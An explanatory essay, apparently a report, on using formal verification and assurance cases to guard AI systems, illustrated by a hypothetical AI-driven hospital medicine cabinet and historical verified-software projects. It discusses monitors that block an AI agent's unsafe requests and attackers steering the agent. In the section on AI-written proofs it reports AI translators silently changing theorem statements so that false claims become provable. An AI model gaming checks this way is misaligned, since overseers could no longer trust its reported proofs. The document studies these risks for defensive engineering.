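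### Pairing a complex system with a simple one

The Sizewell B nuclear power station in England has two systems that can shut down its reactor. The main one ran on about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it had no faults, so the requirement was that it fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) asked how much confidence the backup's simplicity adds.

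If the main system and its backup were both complex, assessors could not just multiply their failure rates, because some situations are harder than others, and one that makes the first system fail is more likely to make the second fail too. Experiments with separately written programs confirmed this. But a simple backup might be perfect, meaning it would never have a critical failure however long it ran. Littlewood and Rushby therefore multiply the main system's failure rate by the probability that the backup is imperfect.

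Call the main system A and the backup B. The argument has three steps:

1. The pair fails only if A fails and B fails too, which requires B to be imperfect.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, that it fails whenever A does. The chance that the pair fails is then at most the chance that A fails on this demand and B is imperfect.
3. B's imperfection is a fixed fact about B, which does not depend on the demand. If the two probabilities are known, learning that B is imperfect gives no information about whether A will fail this time. The two events are therefore independent, and their probabilities multiply.

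The same reasoning applies to a monitor that blocks a bad action. Suppose the cabinet's agent requests an overdose on one order in 1,000, and the probability that the dose check is imperfect is one in 100:

```
P(overdose) ≤ 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000
```

The hospital could support the first figure with about 3,000 trial orders, and the second with the proof and other evidence about the check. Testing the whole cabinet to one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trial orders.

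In practice nobody knows the two probabilities, and assessors' beliefs about them may be linked. If the agent makes a strange mistake in a trial, the assessors may wonder whether the developers misunderstood the requirements, which would also cast doubt on the check. Littlewood and Rushby put all such shared doubt into a separate term, C:

```
P(failure) ≤ C + P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)
```

With C at one in 100,000, the bound is about two in 100,000.

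The calculation depends heavily on C. Suppose the agent and the check both take their limits from the same list, and the list gives 10 milligrams for a drug whose safe maximum is 1. The agent requests 8 milligrams, the check allows it, and both have followed their requirements. If there is a one in 100 chance that the list contains such an error, and the error would affect one order in 100, it adds one in 10,000 to the risk. That is ten times the original bound, and further work on the proof would not reduce it. Littlewood and Rushby make the more pessimistic assumption that a shared fault causes failure every time, which would put the bound at about one in 100.

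In February 2005, a shared fault of this kind caused two engines of an Airbus A340 to lose power over Europe while there was plenty of fuel in other tanks. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. Two computers managed the movement of fuel between tanks, and the one the system judged healthier was in control. It gave the right commands, but a fault stopped them from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. The designers had used the same wrong idea of a "healthy" computer in the main system and in the logic for its backup. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor should check properties taken from the aircraft's overall safety argument, such as the minimum fuel in each tank, because the error is often in a component's own requirements.

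Shared doubt also limits how much further proof can help. Even if both probabilities were one in 10,000, making their product one in 100 million, C would keep the bound near one in 100,000. British nuclear assessors do not usually accept a smaller figure for faults that two systems share. Their caution seems justified, since Strigini (2025) observes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that the expensive analyses behind claims that accidents will be very rare are "so often wrong".

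The figure of one in 1,000 comes from ordinary orders, but an attacker would choose orders that make the AI agent fail. If the attacker always succeeds, the first factor rises to 1 and the bound to one in 100, so protection depends entirely on the check. The multiplication also applies only to the must-not-do requirement. For the must-do requirement, the check adds a way to fail, because the cabinet doesn't deliver a needed dose if the agent never requests it or if the check wrongly blocks it.

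### Where a proof sits in an assurance case

A hospital has to combine the proof with everything else it knows. An assurance case does this in a structured argument, usually made of claims, the evidence for them, and the reasoning that connects the two. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, list formal methods as one of seven families of evidence, alongside others such as experiments, expert judgement and records from use. Part of the cabinet's case might look like this:

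```
CLAIM: the cabinet is acceptably safe on this ward

  Supporting claim                             Evidence
  The dose limits suit these patients          pharmacists' review
  The check never passes a dose over the limit machine-checked proof
  Every request goes through the check         code review, attempted break-ins
  The drawer releases what the check allowed   10,000 test releases
  Urgent orders reach a person in time         timed drills, staff rotas
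  The agent's advice does not mislead nurses   supervised trial
```

The proof supports only one of the six claims. If assessors have a 1% doubt about each claim, adding the doubts gives a cautious total of 6%, which a flawless proof would reduce only to 5%. But if their doubt about the check would have been 20% without a proof, the proof has reduced the total from 25% to 6%. A proof therefore adds the most confidence where the code is the main source of doubt, and very little where the doubt is about the patients or the nurses.

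Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby warn that people who write safety cases tend to look for support and overlook problems. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), they recommend adding "defeaters", which are explicit doubts about any part of the argument, such as "the drawer may open when the power returns after a cut". The writers must then refute each doubt or openly accept it as a remaining risk. They must also separate what they measured from what they want to conclude. For example, it takes several more steps to get from the measurement "the proof tool accepted the theorem" to the conclusion "this patient will not get an overdose".

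### Bloomfield and Rushby on AI

Bloomfield and Rushby consider a proof stronger in principle than statistical testing if engineers have dealt with doubts about its assumptions, because a proof covers every condition. They compare such a proof with the argument that a civil nuclear reactor cannot explode like a bomb because its core holds too little fissile material. That argument is much more convincing than a calculation that such an explosion is unlikely.

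They divide the engineering of critical systems into eight steps, from describing the environment to writing the assurance case. They report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, even though the industry uses very little formal verification. The failures were in the safety requirements and the work behind them, as with the 737 MAX, so they do not conclude that AI mainly needs more proofs. The aviation record is strong evidence that better proofs would have prevented few crashes. It is weaker evidence about AI, where engineers lack the detailed specifications and readable code that made ordinary verification so effective.

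Bloomfield and Rushby criticize Guaranteed Safe AI because its world model, specification and verifier cover only three of the eight steps. The proposal doesn't explicitly include hazard analysis, validation of the requirements or the assurance case itself, which they consider the hardest steps and the most likely to fail. They still rate it above the company and government safety frameworks they examined, which rely on methods such as random testing and staged attacks. They write that these methods "deliver very low confidence" for a system that nobody understands in detail.

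*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), an earlier report by the same pair, explains their standard, which is that engineers should have near-complete understanding of how any critical component behaves. This is infeasible for today's AI. The June 2025 revision uses the somewhat softer phrase "thorough understanding". Their answer is to trust the AI less and guard it with simpler systems, including conventionally engineered, highly assured components, so that several layers would have to fail before anyone was hurt. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they complain that attention has been moving from the "safe use of AI" to "safe AI".

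The advice suits the cabinet because its dose check needs only numbers. It is harder to follow when the guard needs its own neural network, for instance to recognise tablets through a camera. The guard could then fail at the same time as the agent, as the runway system's three networks did in the dark. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that using different layers improves safety, but by an amount that is very hard to measure.

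### The case for broad testing

Some researchers think people learn more about an AI system by observing it in many situations than by proving a few narrow properties. Much of the argument comes from Lee and colleagues. Traditional engineers specify what a system will do before they build it, but AI developers discover what a model can do only after training it. The model's behaviour can also change with the wording of a request, or when a supplier updates it without notice. A list of properties written in advance will therefore leave out behaviour that nobody has seen yet, and evidence about that behaviour has to come largely from experiments.

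Shaw argues that fitness for the task is often a better goal than formally verified correctness, but does not claim that testing beats proof. Much of what makes a system fit is missing from its specification, because the people who know it have not written it down or do not realize they know it. Shaw once visited a chemical plant that had just moved its monitoring into a central control room. The operators found they had less control than they expected, because they were used to noticing trouble from a new smell or a changed sound as they walked around. A nurse who notices that a patient looks unusually drowsy has similar knowledge, which the cabinet's specification probably does not include.

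Testing, unlike proof, can also cover harms that no rule mentions. If the hospital supervises 3,000 orders and nobody comes to harm, it can be 95% confident that the rate of harm is below one in 1,000. That rate counts every kind of harm the supervisors would recognise, including harm from bad advice to nurses and dangerous pairs of drugs. The proof of the dose check covers only overdoses, but it can support a claim about them that would take millions of trial orders to test. The hospital would also have to repeat the trial, but not the proof, for each new version of the agent.

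## What did high-assurance software cost, and what did it deliver?

Since the 1990s, engineers have applied formal methods to naval equipment, aircraft, driverless trains and operating systems. A few teams recorded how much work this took and how many faults it found. A hospital can use these figures to help estimate what a verified dose check would cost, although most of the figures come from people who built the systems or sold the method.

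### A warship's helicopter computer

SHOLIS is a computer for Royal Navy ships that compares sensor readings with the safe limits for operating a given type of helicopter. It must warn the crew when conditions exceed those limits, and it must not raise a false alarm, which could keep a helicopter from landing safely. *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?* (King, Hammond and colleagues, 2000) describes how the British firm Praxis wrote the software in the 1990s and proved that it met both requirements.

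The team first wrote a 300-page specification in English and in Z, a mathematical notation. Two engineers then wrote about 150 proofs about the specification, filling 500 pages. Most of these checked that each operation had a defined result in every situation where it could occur. Programmers wrote the code in SPARK, a version of the Ada language without Ada's ambiguous features. The SPARK tools generated about 9,000 statements for the team to prove. A third were about whether safety-critical routines met the specification, and the rest were about whether the code was free of run-time errors such as overflow. The tools proved three quarters of the statements automatically. The project took 19 person-years and produced about 27,000 lines of Ada, plus 20,000 lines of annotations for the proofs.

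*The Value of Verification*, an earlier paper by the same team, breaks down the faults and the effort by phase. The last column here is the first percentage divided by the second.

| Phase | Faults found | Effort | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs about the specification | 16% | 2.5% | 6.4 |
| System validation tests | 21.5% | 9.5% | 2.3 |
| Proofs about the code | 5.5% | 4% | 1.4 |
| Integration tests | 1% | 1% | 1.0 |
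| Unit tests | 16% | 25% | 0.6 |
| Acceptance tests | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0.3 |

The engineers found most of the remaining faults while specifying, designing and coding. The proofs about the specification took about half a person-year and found as many faults as the unit tests, which took nearly five person-years.

The order of the work affects these ratios, because the specification proofs came first, when the most faults were left to find, and the code proofs came after much of the testing. King and colleagues also did not compare how serious the faults were. A better comparison comes from a period when an independent team was writing 300 pages of test cases from the same specification, with similar effort. The provers found 50 faults in the specification and the test writers found four, although both teams had already reviewed it. Even this comparison favours the provers somewhat, because the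 test writers' main job was to write tests.

Testing found faults that the proofs could not. Many of the faults found in system validation were in the requirements or in the team's translation of them into Z. Other tests exposed errors in two small but critical calculations, which the proofs could not catch because SPARK's proof model could not represent rounding precisely. King and colleagues give no figure for faults after delivery because the Navy was still evaluating the system.

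### Tokeneer

The US National Security Agency (NSA) wanted to find out whether high-assurance methods could be affordable, so it paid Praxis to rebuild part of Tokeneer, a system that controls the door to a secure room. The software compares a visitor's fingerprint with data on a smart card and unlocks the door if they match and the visitor has permission. *Engineering the Tokeneer Enclave Protection Software* (Barnes, Chapman and colleagues, 2006) reports that three people working part-time produced 9,939 lines of core code in 260 person-days, or 38 lines per person-day, including specification and proof. Independent testers simulated a year of use in a couple of weeks and found no defects in the core.

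The full effort was probably more than 260 days, since that figure excludes the independent testers' work. System testing took only 4% of the effort, compared with the firm's usual 25%. At the usual share, the project would have taken about 333 days. The team also simulated the fingerprint and encryption components instead of building them. *A Look at Zero-Defect Code* (2008), a blog post, argues that repetitive lines in the code inflate the productivity figure.

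The NSA released the whole project to the public in 2008. *Experiences in the Industrial use of Formal Methods* (Barnes, 2011) reports that outsiders had since found five defects in the core, about one for every 2,000 lines. Two were harmless and three could have weakened security. According to Barnes, newer tools would have caught one of the three, proving the remaining security properties would have caught another, and measuring test coverage could have exposed the last.

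Wallenburg (2017), in *Safe and Secure Software Using SPARK*, shows an error from the original release that had escaped testing. In simplified form, the code was:

```
if RawDuration * 10 <= Largest and RawDuration * 10 >= Smallest then
    Value := RawDuration * 10
```

The first line should reject any duration that is too long, but the result of the multiplication can exceed the largest number the computer can store. On a 32-bit machine that ignores such overflows, 429,496,730 times 10 comes out as 4, so the check could accept an enormous duration as a tiny one. The medicine cabinet's check could fail in the same way if it converted grams to milligrams before comparing the dose with the maximum.

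Five defects in nearly 10,000 lines is still a very good result, but "zero defects" meant only that the first testers could find none.

### The C-130J transport aircraft

Lockheed used SPARK for most of the mission computer software on its C-130J military transport. The software for the mission computers and their backups came to about 200,000 lines. According to *SPARK*, a brochure from the supplier, Praxis Critical Systems, Lockheed claimed ten times the usual quality for such software, four times the productivity of comparable earlier programmes, and half the development cost of typical non-critical code.

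The best-documented saving was 80% of Lockheed's expected budget for the coverage testing that level A requires, which Chapman reports in *Industrial Experience with SPARK*. Lockheed achieved it using only SPARK's simplest automatic analysis, before anyone had carried out proofs. Chapman also credits Lockheed's mature process, its precise requirements, and test cases generated directly from those requirements.

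*Correctness By Construction* (Amey, 2002) gives an example of how the analysis saved money. A function decided whether to ring a bell in the cockpit. It returned "true" for a warning and "false" for an advisory, but the programmer had forgotten the third kind of alert, a caution. For a caution, the function returned whatever was in memory, which was usually the right answer. Engineers spent a week testing without finding the fault, and the SPARK tool then found it in 20 minutes.

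Britain's defence ministry later paid for an independent review of the aircraft's software. Amey reports that the SPARK code had a tenth of the errors of the ordinary Ada code, which had a tenth of the errors of the C code. Amey also states that all this code had already passed level A certification. Daniels, who led one of the review teams, disputes this in *Thorough Test Suite?* (2019), recalling that schedule pressure made the reviewers analyse most of the code before it had been fully tested. If Daniels is right, the review did not measure how many errors certified code contains.

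This objection does not undermine the comparison between languages, but the comparison is weak evidence that SPARK alone made the difference. Different subcontractors wrote the programs, and the SPARK program had an unusually precise specification. Daniels reports that it had four anomalies per thousand lines, while the worst C program, whose design did not match its requirements, had 500. The anomalies also ranged from defects that threatened the flight to spelling mistakes in documents, according to *Autonomous Vehicles and "Hacking" Threats*, a message on the same mailing list.

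*Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned* (German, 2003) puts the average cost of such a review at under $13 million per type of aircraft, or less than 0.4% of its development cost. The review covers about 500,000 safety-critical lines, so it costs under $26 a line. Full formal verification proceeded at about five lines per person-day, so the same code would take about 100,000 person-days, or roughly 450 person-years.

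### A kernel, a metro, a cloud service and a helicopter

The most ambitious proof concerned seL4, an operating system kernel, which is the program that controls every other program's access to memory and devices. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a proof that its 8,700 lines of C do what the specification requires. The proof took about 20 person-years, compared with about two to design and write the kernel. Nearly half of the 20 went into tools and methods that later projects could reuse. The team considered the proof cheap compared with industry's rule-of-thumb cost for a high-level security evaluation, which would have provided less assurance. Testing had found 16 defects in the C code, and the proof found another 144.

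Line 14 of the Paris metro opened in 1998 with driverless trains. The developers of its safety-critical software used the B method, in which engineers refine an abstract specification step by step into code and prove that each step agrees with the one before. The software was 86,000 lines of Ada and required about 27,800 proofs. Tools completed 92% of the proofs, and people spent about seven person-months on the rest. The developers dropped unit testing for this code and reported no faults in it during later tests or early service.

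Amazon uses formal methods in a less demanding way. Since 2011, engineers in its cloud division have modeled their designs in the notation TLA+, and a tool searches each model for sequences of events that break a requirement. This checks the design but not the code. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) cites a bug in the DynamoDB database that design reviews, code reviews and testing had all missed. According to *Formal Methods* (Huisman, Gurov and Malkis, 2020), Amazon believes the methods improve quality and bring products to market sooner. Amazon's engineers have written that new users get useful results after two or three weeks.

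DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested whether verified software can withstand attack. In its HACMS programme, which began in 2012, teams used seL4 and other verified components to rebuild parts of the software on a small quadcopter and on Boeing's unmanned Little Bird helicopter. Before the rebuild, attackers had easily taken over the quadcopter. In a later test on the helicopter, attackers received the source code and control of the camera software, a non-critical part of the system. In six weeks, they could not break out of that part to disrupt the flight.

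The table collects the figures. A dash means that there is no comparable one.

| Case | Lines of code | Effort | Faults found by formal work | Faults found later | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHOLIS | 27,000 | 19 person-years, 6.5% of it on proof | 50 in the specification, others in the code | – | testing on the same project |
| Tokeneer | 9,939 | 260 person-days | – | none at first, five by 2011 | no parallel project |
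| C-130J mission computer | 200,000 | – | – | 4 anomalies per 1,000 lines | other programs on the aircraft |
| seL4 | 8,700 | 20 person-years for the proof | 144 in the C code | – | a rule of thumb for security evaluations |
| Paris metro line 14 | 86,000 | 7 person-months for manual proofs | – | none reported in early service | no parallel project |
| Amazon | designs only | 2–3 weeks to learn | serious design bugs | – | earlier reviews and tests |
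| HACMS | – | – | – | attackers failed in six weeks | the original quadcopter |

"Formally verified" software can take very different amounts of work. Tokeneer's engineers produced 38 finished lines a day, while the seL4 proof alone covered about two lines per person-day. This is partly because kernel code is unusually hard to reason about, but the seL4 team also proved much more. Tokeneer's proofs about the code ruled out run-time errors and established some security properties, whereas seL4's cover all of the kernel's specified behaviour.

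### The bugs that remained

In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues published a study that tested C compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. They found more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested crashed or produced wrong code at some point. After about six years of computing time, they had found no wrong-code errors in the verified middle part of CompCert, the compiler described earlier, but they had found such errors in the equivalent part of every other compiler.

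They did find bugs in CompCert's unverified parts. In one case, a number was too large for its field in a processor instruction. CompCert's mathematical model of the processor omitted the size of that field because its developers had assumed that the next program in the chain would catch such numbers. The proof was correct for this incomplete model.

Pedro Fonseca and colleagues reported a similar pattern in 2017 in three verified distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate and must stay consistent when some fail. Through testing and code review, they found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong results. Eleven were in the unverified code that connected the proved part to the operating system and the network, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. They found no bugs in the protocols that the developers had proved correct.

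These results are strong evidence that proof works on the code it covers. They also suggest that a tester at the cabinet would do better to examine the program that passes the agent's requests to the dose check, and the motor controller that receives the check's result, than to retest the proved comparison.

### Precise specification or proof?

Much of the benefit in these cases may have come from writing precise requirements, which costs far less than proving that the code meets them. Barnes writes that many benefits of formal notations come from the attention to detail they require, often before anyone runs a tool.

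The SHOLIS records allow a rough division. King and colleagues sorted 32 of the faults found through proofs about operations:

| Fault in the specification | Number |
|---|---|
| An operation contradicted itself or another rule | 11 |
| Some combination of inputs had no defined result | 7 |
| It described the wrong behaviour | 6 |
| It ignored what the user had done earlier | 4 |
| It left some result unspecified | 4 |

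The engineers noticed nearly a third of these faults, the six cases of wrong behaviour and the four unspecified results, because they had to understand each operation thoroughly to write its proof. These ten faults did not make a proof fail. However, writing the specification in Z and having two teams review it had not been enough to expose the contradictions and the missing cases.

Evidence from another Praxis system supports the cheaper methods. The system issues security certificates for smart cards. Praxis High Integrity Systems (2006) reports 0.04 defects per thousand lines and a productivity of 28 lines a day. Chapman describes how automatic analysis helped with the system's security-critical core, and mentions no proofs about that code.

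Nichols (2020), in *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development*, examined 35 industrial projects that used ordinary tools for finding faults in code without running it. A model built from their records suggests that the tools reduced remaining defects and total effort. The saving depends on how long faults take to fix when they are found late. In the avionics organisation, a fault took about 5 minutes to fix if a programmer found it while reviewing the code, and nearly 4 hours if it surfaced in system testing. In a business software organisation, the corresponding times were 5 and 9 minutes.

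For most software, a precise specification and automatic analysis probably bring most of the savings in development. Full proof is more useful where the remaining faults are rare or an attacker will search for them. The seL4 proof found nine times as many defects in the C code as earlier testing had, and the attackers in HACMS had six weeks to look for a mistake.

### How good is this evidence?

None of these cases was a controlled experiment in which two similar teams built the same system with and without proof. King and colleagues say so about SHOLIS, and add that 330 faults on one project are too few to be conclusive. The teams were also unusually skilled. All the engineers on SHOLIS's proofs had years of experience with formal methods. Barnes and colleagues asked whether anyone outside Praxis could follow the Tokeneer process, and warned that many organisations would face a steep learning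 curve. Li, Lam and colleagues at the defence company BAE Systems still call that learning curve a major obstacle in *Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase (Experience report)* (2026).

Success stories are also easier to publish than failures. Many of them, according to Huisman and colleagues, depended on one academic who worked hard to adapt a tool to a company's software. They consider it "very difficult, if not impossible" to give concrete figures for costs and benefits. Part of the reason, Bernardi and colleagues explain, is that when verification finds a bug, engineers fix it and the failure never happens, so there is hardly anything to measure. The essay *please measure verification burden* describes existing estimates of the human effort that proofs take as anecdotes and "massive confidence intervals on napkins".

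The best-known sceptical study is Shari Lawrence Pfleeger and Les Hatton's 1997 examination of an air-traffic information system that Praxis had built for London. The developers had specified parts of the system formally and designed others informally, so Pfleeger and Hatton could compare the two approaches within one project. They found no compelling evidence that formal design alone had produced better code. The delivered system was still very reliable, which they attributed to thorough unit testing combined with formal specification, which had led to simpler components. The developers did very little proof, so the study is a better test of formal specification than of formal verification.

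Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025) interviewed 30 people who prove programs correct, and analysed 29 of the interviews in *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*. When asked where verification is worth the effort, 22 said a key criterion is how critical the software is, and eight mentioned how many people use the code. Eleven said verification needs well-defined requirements, and four said it suits code that seldom changes. Ten raised the balance of costs and benefits as a barrier, and one called verification "ridiculously expensive".

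These doubts are significant because the sample was likely to favour verification. Most of the interviewees were researchers, and 17 of the original 30 had helped develop the tools they used. Galois, which sells formal methods work, explains in *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods* that clients who pay for a few tests will probably see a few bugs soon afterwards, whereas they must fund the specification, the training and sometimes new tools before they can get a proof.

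### A break-even calculation

Suppose verification costs an extra amount E and saves S in testing and repairs. Let L be the loss from one serious failure, and r the number of such failures that the hospital can expect verification to prevent over the system's life. Verification pays for itself if:

```
E < S + r × L
```

These figures are illustrative. If proving the cabinet's dose check costs $100,000 and saves $40,000, the proof has to prevent at least $60,000 in losses to break even. If an overdose costs $2 million, r must be at least 0.03, or about a one-in-33 chance of preventing one overdose. For a program that prints the hospital's menus, where a failure costs $500, a proof with the same cost and savings would have to prevent 120 failures.

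The answer also depends on how many cabinets run the check and how often the check changes. If the manufacturer sells 500 cabinets that run the same check, the cost is spread across them, and the proof has to prevent only 0.00006 overdoses per cabinet. Widely used code, such as a compiler or a kernel, is therefore a good candidate for proof. But if the manufacturer changes the check ten times and spends another $15,000 on the proof each time, r has to reach 0.105 for a single cabinet.

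The hardest figure to estimate is r. It includes only failures that the proof would prevent, so it can be small even when failures are common. Suppose the hospital expects 0.1 overdoses over the cabinet's life, and 80% of that risk comes from wrong limits in the drug list. A perfect proof of the code could prevent at most 0.02 overdoses, so it would not pay for itself. The hospital would do better to pay pharmacists to check the list.

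### Which savings carry over to AI?

The teams in these cases could write down their requirements and keep them fairly stable, and they wrote their code so that tools could analyse it. A trained model has neither advantage. Chapman describes a project that had only the first. Its engineers generated a control system's code from diagrams, tested it, and only then tried to convert it to SPARK. The generator had arranged the data in a way that was hard to analyse, the changes came late, and the finished system did not meet its requirements. A large neural network is a more extreme case, because engineers cannot rearrange its weights by hand to make a proof easier.

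Lockheed saved money because most programming errors never reached the test stage. Nothing comparable removes errors from a model before testing, so the reduction in testing does not apply to the model.

The benefits of a precise specification carry over much better, because they do not depend on how the agent works. The kinds of fault the SHOLIS engineers found could all occur in the cabinet's rules. Two rules could contradict each other when an urgent order exceeds the maximum. The rules could also omit patients with no recorded weight, or ignore earlier doses. Finding such faults on paper costs little, and the corrected rules remain useful when the hospital replaces the model. This works only for rules that people can state precisely.

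HACMS is the closest precedent for containing an AI agent, since the helicopter stayed under control even though part of its software was compromised. But the camera didn't need access to the flight controls, so the designers could isolate it from them completely. The cabinet's agent must be able to request drugs, so isolation cannot replace the dose check.

The historical rates do apply to the check, because it is ordinary code. If a full version with timers, records and daily totals runs to 500 lines, a team at Tokeneer's pace would need about 13 person-days to specify, write and partly prove it. At seL4's pace, a complete proof would take about 250 person-days. Both rates come from expert teams working before AI could write proofs, and neither estimate includes the pharmacists' work on the limits or the supervised trial of the agent.

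## What stays expensive when AI writes the proofs?

Proofs about software used to be expensive mainly because experts had to write them. The proof of the seL4 kernel took about 20 person-years. By 2026, AI models could do much of this work. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes a compiler proof that took an AI about 96 hours; a comparable one had taken people months. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

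### Trusting the checker instead of the author

Nobody has to read those 13 million lines, because proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq check proofs with a small program called a kernel. The kernel accepts each step only if it follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules. If the dose check contained the mistake "dose > max + 1" and an AI tried to prove it correct, the kernel would reject every attempt. The AI can guess or even try to cheat, and a failed attempt wastes only computing time.

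The kernel could have a bug, and a long proof could rest on a convenient extra axiom. Keles, a programmer, notes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) that when people discuss new Lean proofs, they now consider whether an AI exploited a kernel bug. These risks are fairly easy to manage because the kernel is small and a tool can list the axioms a proof uses.

The larger risks are in what the kernel does not check. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, explain in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that people still have to find out whether the definitions describe the real program and whether the theorem is what they wanted. This is easy for Fermat's theorem, because the statement fits on one line and mathematicians agree on what it means, but it can take a long time for software. For example, the Ethereum Foundation lists what readers must trust in one set of proofs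 about a system that runs programs for RISC-V, a type of processor. They must trust the mathematical model of the processor, the tools that translated the code and the model into Lean, and the theorem statements, among other things. These remain part of the trusted base whether a person or an AI writes the proof.

### 123 open-source libraries

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, had Claude write proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). Anthropic took on the project because it believed AI now finds and exploits bugs so easily that the standard defences are no longer enough.

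The requirements came from tests that already existed. The libraries are part of OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds open-source code huge numbers of generated inputs and looks for crashes. Each of these fuzz tests has an entry point, a short program that passes the input to some part of the library. Anthropic turned the expected result of a test into a property of the compiled program, roughly like this:

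```
test:      for every input the fuzzer has tried,  the program exits normally
property:  for every input under 64 MB,           the program exits normally
```

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), exiting normally means the program does not crash, misuse memory or fail an assertion (a check programmers write into the code). The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so no fuzzer could try them all.

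Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, whose kernel checked them. The work took a few weeks and covered 239 entry points. The proofs total 180 million lines, or about 750,000 per entry point, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026). Keles puts the total at a billion lines of Rocq, but may be counting something different.

The project also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. If Claude patched a library before proving the property, the proof covers only the patched version. Anyone who runs the old version still has the bug. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for targets that needed no changes, and the specifications for targets that Claude could not prove. It has invited others to check the work.

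The proofs are about compiled RISC-V programs, so they do not depend on the compiler. They do depend on a model of the processor and of Linux, in which each program runs as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory. The guarantee excludes other kinds of bugs and any application that calls a library in a way the entry points do not cover. The restriction to RISC-V may not last long. A week later, the security company Zellic published a proof about a whole program running on x86, which is far more common and harder to model. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, believes the proof is the first of its kind.

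Nearly everything in the OSS-Fuzz property is a prohibition. Taken literally, "exits normally" also requires the program to finish, but that is a modest must-do requirement. An image library that turned every photograph into a black rectangle could satisfy the whole property. Assertions can require more if a programmer has written one that compares a result with the right answer. These few weeks are not comparable with the years spent on seL4, because its proof covers far more.

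People can also use AI to prove what a program is for. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, describes lean-zip, a compression program with a proof of this requirement:

```
for every file x:  decompress(compress(x)) = x
```

This is a very useful must-do requirement, because losing data is the worst thing a compression program can do. But it is incomplete, since a program that left every file unchanged would satisfy it without saving any space.

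In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) proved several of the Signal messaging protocol's security guarantees for compiled code, including that the parties are who they claim to be and that stealing current keys does not expose earlier messages. A person guided the agent that wrote the specifications, while other agents searched for the proofs on their own. The proof is about 6.5 million lines long and rests on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people have to trust. At an assumed 100 lines an hour, one person would need 65,000 hours to read the proof and 260 hours to read the trusted lines. That is much less than reading the proof, but 260 hours of expert reading is still a lot of work for a fairly narrow result. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that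 the proof covers a test program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole Signal library.

### The software around an AI model

AI companies could use the same methods on the ordinary software that their models depend on, such as operating systems and network connections. The research organisation RAND has funded a trial on this kind of software. Galois' *High Voltage* describes how Galois and the company Math, Inc. plan to verify about 1,200 lines of the Linux kernel faster than people feasibly could by hand. These lines carry out the opening exchange of WireGuard, which sets up encrypted connections between computers. The companies aim to prove that the code follows its protocol and uses memory safely.

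If the hospital's cabinet reached its AI model through WireGuard, such a proof would make it harder for an outsider to read patients' records or forge a request. It would not make the model's own requests any safer, since an encrypted connection carries a request for 50 milligrams as reliably as a request for 5. Verified infrastructure protects a model from interference and can help contain it. Verifying the model's behaviour would mean proving something about which requests it makes, which none of these projects attempts. They verify code that people or compilers wrote as explicit instructions, so they don't face the difficulties of verifying trained weights.

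### How a wrong requirement passes the checker

Suppose the hospital has a rule for very premature babies. A baby lighter than 1 kilogram may receive at most a tenth of a milligram of a certain drug per kilogram of body weight. The programmer forgets to divide by ten, so the program releases w milligrams to a baby who weighs w kilograms. An AI then writes the formal requirement and the proof. Here are four requirements it might write:

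| | If this is true | then the program must ensure | Result for the faulty program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 0 < w < 1 | released ≤ w / 10 | the proof fails |
| Weak | 0 < w < 1 | released ≥ 0 | the proof succeeds |
| Wrongly translated | 0 < w < 1 | released ≤ w × 10 | the proof succeeds |
| Vacuous | 0 < w < 1, and w is a whole number | released ≤ w / 10 | the proof succeeds |

Three of the four proofs are valid, even though a baby weighing 0.8 kilograms would get ten times the permitted dose. The problem with the last one is the hardest to spot because its conclusion is exactly right. The requirement applies to no baby, because no whole number lies between 0 and 1. A programmer could cause this just by storing weights as whole kilograms.

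The same thing has happened in a test, described by Tolmach and Klaus, of AI systems that translate mathematics into Lean. Researchers gave one system the deliberately false step that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The system declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false step became provable. The researchers found such silent changes in all the specially trained translators they tested, and most of all in those best at translating true statements. One likely reason is that training that rewards finished proofs also rewards changing the statement until a proof exists.

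### How often AI gets the requirement wrong

In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), Wang, Chen and colleagues tested whether AI models write formal specifications that match the stated requirements. They collected 1,403 C programs that people had written for programming contests. Of these, 903 gave wrong answers. The models received each program with the English description of its task and wrote a formal specification without being told whether the program was correct. If the specification is faithful, verification should fail for a wrong program.

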